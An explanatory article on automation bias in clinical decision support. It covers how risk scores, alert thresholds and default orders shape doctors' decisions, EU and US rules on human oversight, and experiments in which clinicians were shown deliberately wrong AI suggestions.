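# How AI outputs shape clinical decisions when patients, staff and relatives are involved

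## How an AI output enters a medical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or advice about a patient while they are deciding on care. Hospitals have used simple forms for decades, such as warnings about drug interactions, reminders of overdue vaccinations and standard sets of orders for pneumonia. Machine learning has added estimates that no guideline contains, such as the chance that a particular patient will need intensive care by tomorrow, and language models have added free text. From here on, "AI output" means any classification, risk score, alert, recommendation, draft text or pre-set order that such a system presents to someone involved in care.

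The person who signs, orders or refuses makes the formal decision and answers for the result. In most hospitals that person is still a clinician. Her signature shows who is responsible but much less about where the decision came from, because the software and its settings may already have determined which patients she looks at, what she reads first and which boxes are ticked before she signs.

### One patient, from two in the morning to the ward round

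Mrs Adler, an invented patient, is 74 and on her third night in hospital with pneumonia. At two in the morning a nurse measures her breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level and types them into her record. Software combines these figures with her age and yesterday's blood tests to give her a deterioration score of 60%. The score is a running estimate of the risk that a hospital patient will soon need urgent care.

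The system sends an alert or starts a process only when a patient's score is above a threshold. Somebody at the hospital or the vendor chose that threshold, probably months ago and with no particular patient in mind. Mrs Adler's score of 60% would alert the night nurse if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 65%. Without an alert, she looks to anyone glancing down the ward list like a patient the software has checked and cleared. But a lower threshold produces more alerts, and each one takes a nurse away from somebody else.

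At seven the resident, the doctor in training who will sign the morning's orders, opens her list of patients, which is sorted by risk score rather than bed number. Mrs Adler is at the top in red, and the resident sees "60%" before she has read the notes or gone to the bed. This will probably cause anchoring, in which a first number or suggestion influences a later judgment. Had she examined Mrs Adler first, she might have put the risk at 20% and then wondered what the software had detected. Instead, she starts at 60% and looks for reasons to lower it. The red type and the sort order are also a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open.

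The resident clicks on Mrs Adler's name and a form opens with three orders already ticked: a repeat blood test, a stronger antibiotic and a move to a high-dependency bed, where nurses watch fewer patients more closely. A language model has drafted the note that justifies the move. The resident doesn't have to accept any of this, but leaving a box ticked takes less thought than unticking it. She also has to think of anything the form leaves out, such as talking to Mrs Adler about whether she wants intensive care at all.

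The system also has a default, which is what happens if nobody intervenes. A request for a high-dependency bed might lapse at nine unless a doctor confirms it, or go through at nine unless a doctor cancels it. On a quiet morning, the two rules may well give the same result. But if the resident is stuck at a cardiac arrest, the request lapses under the first rule and goes through under the second, without anyone having made a decision. Researchers have tested defaults in routine care, with referrals to palliative care.

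Suppose the resident does get to the bedside. Mrs Adler is sitting up and eating breakfast. The nurse explains that the two o'clock readings were taken right after a walk to the bathroom. Her daughter, on the phone, says that her mother has breathed like that for years. The score includes none of this, and the resident now leans against the move. Refusing it would be an override, a decision to act against an AI output, often with a recorded reason. She can accept the orders with one click, but refusing them opens a menu of reasons, none of which fits, and leaves an entry in the record under her name. If Mrs Adler gets worse at noon, a reviewer will find that entry quickly. Few reviewers would ask the resident why she trusted the score if she had accepted the move. A hospital could require a short written reason in both cases, or in neither, without changing the algorithm.

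In their review *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that recommends discharge home with physical therapy for a patient who cannot walk on level ground and whose home has stairs at the entrance and more up to the bedroom. They argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, a clinician who adopts it has not really made it her own, and the vendor's decision support is actually "decision substitution". They partly blame productivity pressure, which tempts staff to substitute the tool for their own judgment regardless of its instructions.

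### When following advice is a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice while discounting evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the resident follows the system and signs Mrs Adler's transfer despite having seen her eating breakfast. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, Mrs Adler is getting worse, but her score is below the 65% alert threshold, so nobody checks on her. Experimenters can provoke commission errors fairly easily, for instance by attaching wrong AI classifications to mammograms. Omission errors are harder to find on a real ward because there is no action to trace.

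Relying on a machine's advice is justified when the advice is better than the clinician's own judgment, and becomes over-reliance when it is worse. The word "bias" is therefore unfair to many clinicians, because it makes any reliance on a machine sound like a mistake.

A single case can't show whether following the AI improves a resident's decisions. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI is right 80 times and the resident, working alone, is right 70 times, and that their mistakes are independent. The AI will be right and the resident wrong in 24 cases, and the reverse will be true in 14. If she always follows the AI, she will make 80 correct decisions instead of 70, but she will also give up a correct view for a wrong one 14 times. Somebody who investigated only those 14 cases would correctly conclude that the AI had made her decisions worse in them, even though it improved her results overall.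 The best argument for keeping a doctor in the process is that she could make 94 correct decisions, but only if she can tell the 14 cases from the 24.

Studies support relying on AI outputs in some cases and not in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial with nearly 106,000 participants in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, so the readers in the AI arm were right to rely on the software. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model on its own scored 92%. The physicians seem to have relied on the model too little, although a written case includes all the relevant facts and a model used on a ward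 would not have them all. Other outputs deserve very little weight, but they can look the same on the screen as reliable ones. One sepsis model already in clinical use reached an area under the curve of 0.63 when outsiders tested it. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Sánchez proposes a distinction between calibrated and uncalibrated reliance. A calibrated clinician works out her own hypotheses before she opens the output, treats it as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. An uncalibrated clinician anchors on the output and defers to it when they disagree. These are the ends of a scale from a single-author narrative review, and nobody has yet shown that moving along it changes patient outcomes. The scale describes Mrs Adler's morning well enough. The score-sorted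 list makes it harder to work in the calibrated order even before the resident starts.

### Measuring the pull

Psychologists who study advice have a simple measure of how far it moves people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the resident examines Mrs Adler before opening the list and puts the risk of deterioration at 20%. She then sees the score of 60% and revises her estimate to 50%. The score was 40 points above her first estimate and she moved 30 points toward it, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. A weight above 1 means she moved past the score, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the score equals her first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

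The weight of advice, 0.75, does not measure whether the change was an improvement, because the formula does not include the true risk. If 55% of patients like Mrs Adler deteriorate, the resident's estimate began 35 points too low and ended 5 points too low. If the true figure is 15%, it began 5 points too high and ended 35 points too high. The revision brought her closer to the truth only if the true risk is above 35%, the midpoint between her two estimates. The weight of advice is 0.75 in all these cases, and it would be the same whether she had thought hard about the score or simply given in to it.

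The number also doesn't show whether the care changed. Suppose the hospital moves patients to high-dependency beds when the doctor puts the risk at 40% or more. The resident's revision from 20% to 50% then leads to a transfer. A colleague who started at 45% and gave the score the same weight would end at about 56%, but would have ordered the transfer without the score.

In practice, the formula is mainly a tool for experiments, because it needs an estimate made before the person saw the advice, and nobody writes one down on an ordinary ward. It also misses much of what happened to Mrs Adler. If the bed request goes through at nine while the resident is two floors away, the resident has no final estimate to put into the formula.

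### What "the clinician decides" means in law

European law treats the clinician's control partly as a matter of product design. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems classed as high-risk to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. For the resident, this would mean having a working way to refuse the transfer and a product that helps her notice her inclination to accept it.

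Being aware of automation bias offers little protection against it. Janhonen and colleagues cite a randomized crossover study from 2023 in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, yet nearly half of the errors they made with its help were related to its misleading effect. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act places the awareness duty on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. In Mrs Adler's case, the context includes the threshold, the sort order and the nine o'clock default, which the hospital may have set itself long after the vendor delivered the product. The Act does give duties to the organisations that use a system, such as assigning oversight to competent staff, but a competent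 resident on a busy morning still sees the list in the order it appears.

The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the medical device rules, it moved them to 2 August 2028. That later date would apply to a deterioration score that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

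Medical devices may be removed from the direct duties before then. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move the device laws to another section of Annex I, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to AI medical devices unless the Commission later introduced specific rules. The European Parliament's public health committee has since backed removing overlapping requirements, but asked that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee's position is not law, and it remains undecided how Article 14 will apply in hospitals, if at all.

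In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the clinician's independence. Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets this exemption in non-binding guidance. The FDA replaced the 2022 version of the guidance on 6 January 2026, then issued the current version on 29 January and published it on its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, covers the 6 January version.

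To escape device status, software must meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, sets out in full:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgment.
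- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA discusses automation bias under the last of these criteria. It defines the bias as over-reliance on an automated suggestion, which can lead to errors of commission or omission. It says the bias grows when action is urgent, because the user has no time to consider anything else, and therefore presumes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion. For example, it classes as a device software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to spot deterioration and alert staff, which is close to Mrs Adler's score. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device. Device status puts a product under FDA oversight but does not ban it. The FDA is in effect conceding that a doctor's signature under time pressure is poor evidence that she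 checked anything.

The FDA is less strict about software when doctors have more time to decide. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside the agency's enforcement, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The agency also says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This allowance is sensible, but it means that a doctor may see one suggestion with no alternative, which can strongly anchor the doctor's judgment.

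The FDA's list of software functions that may not count as medical devices includes standard order sets that a clinician can choose from. Mrs Adler's alert and the order form behind it could therefore fall under different rules, although the resident sees them within a minute of each other. The exemption depends on the software's intended use and the information supplied with it. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. It also recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, though the resident may not read it.

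The exemption covers only advice to professionals. If the software had sent the same 60% to Mrs Adler's daughter's phone with a recommendation, it would meet the definition of a device, no matter how much time the daughter had to think about it.

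## Doctors shown a wrong AI classification

To test whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes, experimenters take cases with a known answer, show doctors a wrong answer labelled as the software's output, and count how many accept it. A hospital could hardly measure this from its own records, because the right answer often comes late or never, and nobody records what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. But the experimenters also choose how often the software is wrong, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

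### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment usually used as a benchmark. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each shown with a category suggested by a supposed AI system. They used the BI-RADS scale, where categories 1 and 2 mean a normal or benign finding, 3 means an uncertain one, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

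| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow a category that was too high, which in a clinic could mean a biopsy for a healthy woman. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

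The last column of the table probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. If an inexperienced radiologist would have graded 60% correctly alone, for example, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder than the rest, part of the gap would have appeared without any AI.

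The error rate is the bigger problem for anyone who runs a screening clinic. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, which Sánchez notes is far above the rate of systems in clinical use. At 30%, the table implies that inexperienced radiologists grade about 62% of mammograms correctly overall. If the system erred in only 5% of cases and they behaved the same way, they would reach about 77%. But with only one mistake in 20, they might check less and follow a larger share of the wrong suggestions. The radiologists in the experiment followed many of them even though frequent mistakes gave them plenty of chances to become suspicious. The experiment can't settle this, because the system was simulated and had only one error rate. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

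Studies that don't plant errors in the AI output get very different results. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read 112 examinations alone and then again with AI output. They changed 9.7% of their classifications, and the share of suspicious breasts they graded as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Experts decided by consensus which breasts were suspicious, and nobody checked their judgments against tissue samples. Still, a clinic that bought a decent product would probably see results closer to these than to Dratsch's table, with the serious errors hard to notice among many small improvements.

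It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If that holds more widely, "automation bias" is partly the ordinary habit of taking advice.

Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions, but an AI system can also fail by missing a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these cases less often and for a shorter time. The readers made omission errors, searching less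 when the AI left no mark on the image. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike Dratsch's, it measured how readers performed without AI.

In a press release from the RSNA, the radiology society that published his study, Dratsch proposed displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. Another team tested a version of the second proposal that same year.

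### A biased model with heatmaps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately trained AI models to be biased, then gave clinicians a way to notice the bias. A model learns whatever patterns in its training data predict the answer, and some of these are shortcuts with no medical basis. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, for example, a model trained on their records can learn that being female lowers the risk. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the team's models was built with such a shortcut and predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

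The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two patients without the model, as a baseline, and others with its ratings. The Hospitalist reports that the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see none. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray that marks the regions on which the model based its prediction.

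AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided. The ordinary model raised this to 75.9% without heatmaps and 77.4% with them. The biased model lowered it to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

A useful explanation should help clinicians trust the good model and distrust the bad one, which would narrow the gap between the two. The gap was 14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.5 with them. The heatmaps may have helped clinicians a little with both models, but they barely helped them tell the models apart.

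In patients over 80, some of the heatmaps marked areas of low bone density, which is closely related to age but has nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies on bone, work out that the model is in effect estimating the patient's age, and then discard a rating that may look plausible for an 85-year-old with a cough. Jabbour describes the failure similarly, saying that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against or towards groups of patients, which probably made the problem harder to recognise.

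Sánchez points out that heatmaps and similar explanations are computed after the prediction and only approximate how the model made it. Small changes to the input can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A clinician who studies a heatmap carefully might therefore still be misled about what the model did.

These findings are a problem for the FDA's exemption, which depends partly on a professional being able to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that analyses X-rays can't qualify for it anyway, and a heatmap is a very brief explanation. Experiments with annotated predictions for nurses and with chatbots for physicians have used longer ones. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study had heatmaps to review, and most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy still occurred.

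An editorial accompanying the study pointed out that the same deference benefits patients when the model is accurate, so a hospital that trained its doctors to distrust every output would also lose the gains from the ordinary model. Those gains were small in this study, at 2.9 to 4.4 points, against a loss of 9 to 11 points from the biased model. On these figures, the losses would outweigh the gains at a hospital without heatmaps if more than about a fifth of its predictions came from the biased model, and at a hospital with heatmaps if more than about a third did.

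### Abandoned judgments and shifted numbers

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) shows what each participant thought about every case before seeing the AI's answer. The 28 participants all worked in pathology; 25 were pathologists, and over half had more than 15 years' experience. They first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with help from an AI.

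The percentage of tumour cells matters because a genetic test needs enough of them in the sample. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may test a sample that contains too little tumour and miss a mutation, which could lead to the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye because counting cells takes too long, and they often disagree.

This study used an AI's real errors instead of planted ones. The team trained a cell detector on one set of breast cancer images, then used it on images of breast and bowel tissue from three sets. It was very accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest.

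The team measured automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias, they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common sequencing method. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), a participant whose estimate had been correct without AI gave an incorrect one when shown a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led a participant to correct a wrong estimate.

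The 7% sounds reassuringly low partly because it is a share of all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong to begin with. This kind of mistake was impossible in those cases, so the rate among the remaining cases must have been higher.

With the AI, pathologists lost more correct judgments than they gained, but their estimates improved on average. Without time pressure, the mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. A hospital that judged the AI by average error alone would miss the lost judgments, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross the 25% threshold. Suppose the true figure is 27%, a pathologist first estimates 34% and the AI gives 14%. If she settles halfway, at 24%, her error shrinks from 7 points to 3, but her estimate is now below 25% and the laboratory may reject a usable sample.

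Anchoring can shift an estimate without taking it across the line. To measure it, the team fitted a statistical model across all 560 judgments:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

So the participants gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier view. The team also calculated a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

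If someone goes from 20% to 50% after advice of 60%, the new measure gives 0.75, the same as the ordinary formula. The two differ if she moves away from the advice. If she goes from 20% to 10%, the ordinary formula gives −0.25 but the new measure gives 0.17, so her resistance registers as mild reliance. The average was 0.51.

That shift towards the AI's estimates isn't obviously too large. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is about the best anyone can do, and people usually move only around 30% of the way towards advice. Worryingly, though, the AI's influence weakened but did not disappear when its estimates were poor.

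Some of the AI's apparent pull may also not be real. Nobody repeated the task without AI after two weeks, and a pathologist who estimates the same image twice will often give two different numbers. Some of the 38 lost and 29 gained judgments were presumably ordinary variation around 25%. The statistical model has a related weakness, because the pathologist and the AI are looking at the same tissue. If her second estimate was more accurate than her first, it would be closer to an accurate AI estimate even if she had ignored the AI. The true effect of the AI is therefore probably smaller than 0.44, though it's hard to believe it is zero.

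For half of the images, participants saw a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the weight of the AI estimate in the statistical model rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Participants abandoned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it. These mistakes were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. The rise in reliance is better supported and agrees with the FDA's view that urgency makes over-reliance worse, although a pathologist's real time pressure comes from a pile of slides rather than a clock on each one.

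### Recoveries that contradicted the label

Doctors who use the same AI system for months should be able to learn from their patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) simulated this process in a single session. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and showed them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

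In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how the AI had labelled them. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

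The physicians' decisions made the label look true. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, they would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who kept a rough tally of recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. But the difference arose entirely because the second group was treated less often, and six or seven more of its patients would have recovered if all 30 had been treated. To notice the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only.

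Even a physician who made that comparison would have had some doubt, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about 28 percentage points. The physicians' ratings for the two groups differed by less than that, 18.5 points. A physician who reasonably believed at the start that the hospital's software had been properly tested could keep believing in a difference of that size without ignoring any evidence.

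The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. In the second group, the average physician had treated about 11 patients and left 19 untreated, which allowed a decent comparison. Chance can hide a small effect in numbers like these, but it can't explain an average rating of 47.2 for a useless drug.

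The AI caused only part of this error. Every physician saw labels, so we can't tell how they would have rated the drug without them. People often believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are also suspiciously close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments, so some physicians may have misread the scale. The label does explain the gap of about 20 points between two groups that differed only in their label.

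Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was fictitious, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to draw on, and doctors are trained to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. The experimenters also didn't say whether the AI had been validated. They argue that even if it was reasonable to treat by label, the physicians' opinion of the drug should have reflected the recoveries. This argument is more convincing for the useless drug than for the useful one.

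In the first experiment, how often physicians gave the drug did not detectably depend on their attitudes to AI or on how reliable they thought the system was. A hospital therefore can't assume that its sceptical doctors will be more likely than others to catch a bad classifier.

### Experience and the refusal of correct advice

The physicians in Vinas's study had no relevant expertise, because nobody could have any. When doctors know the subject, experience generally protects them from AI errors, but how much varies widely. In Rosbach's study, each step up a four-step experience scale lowered reliance by only 0.06. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI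 but only 7 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either sensible or badly wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible, but in only 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, the rate fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. When the AI gave a falsely low risk estimate for a cancer, the junior residents' rate fell from 92% to 48%. On a five-point scale of confidence in the AI's estimate, the senior residents' median dropped from 5 to 1 when the estimate was wrong, while the juniors'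 dropped only from 4 to 3.

The senior residents did much better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, which is odd if experience protects against wrong AI classifications. The residents' task was probably easier, because the cases were written reports, so they did not have to find anything in an image, and the wrong estimates were typically about 40 points away from the sensible ones. All the senior residents had also finished a rotation in breast imaging. With ten residents in each group, the study can't separate the effect of that rotation from that of years in training.

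In the largest of these experiments, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums. For each, they chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind it and an acute infection, the diagnosis that often leads to antibiotics. They then saw the photographs again with the output of a fictitious AI, which was right about 18 and wrong about three. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

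On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while the participants' average confidence stayed the same. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, a larger drop in percentage points than in any other group. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced participants were misled more often, but the most experienced doctors' advantage was mainly that they started higher. The exact size of their drop is uncertain because it is based on only 34 doctors and three photographs.

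Hedman's data also include the opposite mistake, failing to use correct advice. Participants who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice ended up right 784 times and stayed wrong 746 times. Those who were right at first and then saw wrong advice switched to a wrong answer 174 times and kept their answer 148 times. Failing to use correct advice therefore accounted for more than four times as many wrong final answers as following wrong advice, mostly because the AI was usually right. Some changes of answer had nothing to do with the AI. In 284 cases, a participant who had been right saw correct advice and still switched to a wrong answer, so some people were evidently guessing.

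The participants ended up right in 51% of the cases where they had at first been wrong and the AI was right, and wrong in 54% of the cases where they had at first been right and the AI was wrong. They gave way to the AI about half the time in both situations. Although the three photographs with wrong advice were harder than the rest, which would have made it more difficult to keep a correct answer, there is little sign that these doctors and students could tell when the AI was right.

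## Doctors consulting a chatbot with planted errors

A heatmap or a suggested BI-RADS category gives a doctor almost nothing to read, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs that name a diagnosis, list findings in its favour and propose tests. When the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor can check those reasons against the case, but they may also convince her. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Doctors can usually choose whether to consult a chatbot, while the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a suggestion with every image.

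### Six cases, three with errors

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Alongside ordinary references, they could open recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of them had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, described these errors as subtle but clinically significant and said trained doctors should be able to identify them.

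Nobody had to open the recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group did.

The researchers scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, using a scheme set out in the trial's first registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). If the patient were Mrs Adler, a physician might list pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. Each plausible diagnosis would earn one point, plus up to two for supporting findings and up to two for opposing findings. The physician would then name the most likely diagnosis, for up to two points, and suggest next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, and the researchers converted the total to a percentage.

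Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was somewhat larger for the first-choice diagnosis, which physicians got right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

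The 14-point loss understates the effect of a planted error on physicians who read it. It is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. If the 30% of physicians who never opened the recommendations also lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who caught an error in one case may have treated the advice in the next one differently.

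But part of that loss is help the physicians didn't get. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the loss was missing help and how much was harm from wrong advice. A hospital deciding whether to allow chatbots needs both figures and a realistic error rate. In the group with planted errors, the chatbot's advice was wrong in half of the cases, an even higher share than in the mammogram experiment.

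The trial also provides little evidence on whether the training was worthwhile, because it included no untrained physicians. After 20 hours of training, these physicians were evidently still influenced by the chatbot's errors, but untrained physicians might have done much worse.

### Machine advice or any bad advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the name that Qazi's team gave the result. They argue that the trial shows the effect of giving doctors wrong information, which could have lowered their scores whatever its source. A bias specific to machines would mean that doctors defer more readily to advice when it comes from software.

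The trial can't separate these readings because every recommendation came from ChatGPT. The missing comparison group is one that receives the same errors, in the same words, from a human expert. A complete test would also need a group that receives correct advice from the expert, since doctors may value good advice differently depending on who gives it. The quantity of interest would then be:

machine-specific effect = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

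The machine-specific effect is how much more wrong advice lowers physicians' scores when it appears to come from ChatGPT than when it appears to come from a senior colleague. If it lowers scores by 14 points from ChatGPT and 6 from the colleague, the effect is 8 points. Measuring this would take a larger trial. With another 44 physicians given the advice as a colleague's and the same spread of scores, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, so the trial could easily miss a modest difference between the two sources.

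The objection is probably right about this trial. The experiment that Sánchez describes also supports it, since wrong advice had a similar effect whether it came from an AI or a human expert. The distinction matters less for patients than for psychologists. Bad advice from one colleague affects the few doctors who ask her, while an error in a popular chatbot can reach every doctor who describes a similar patient. The colleague may also have seen the patient herself.

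The remedy depends on who is right. Reminding doctors that machines make mistakes should help if they trust machines too much, but if they are just poor at spotting bad advice, they need a better way to tell which recommendations to doubt.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried both remedies together in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups had access to recommendations with errors in three cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

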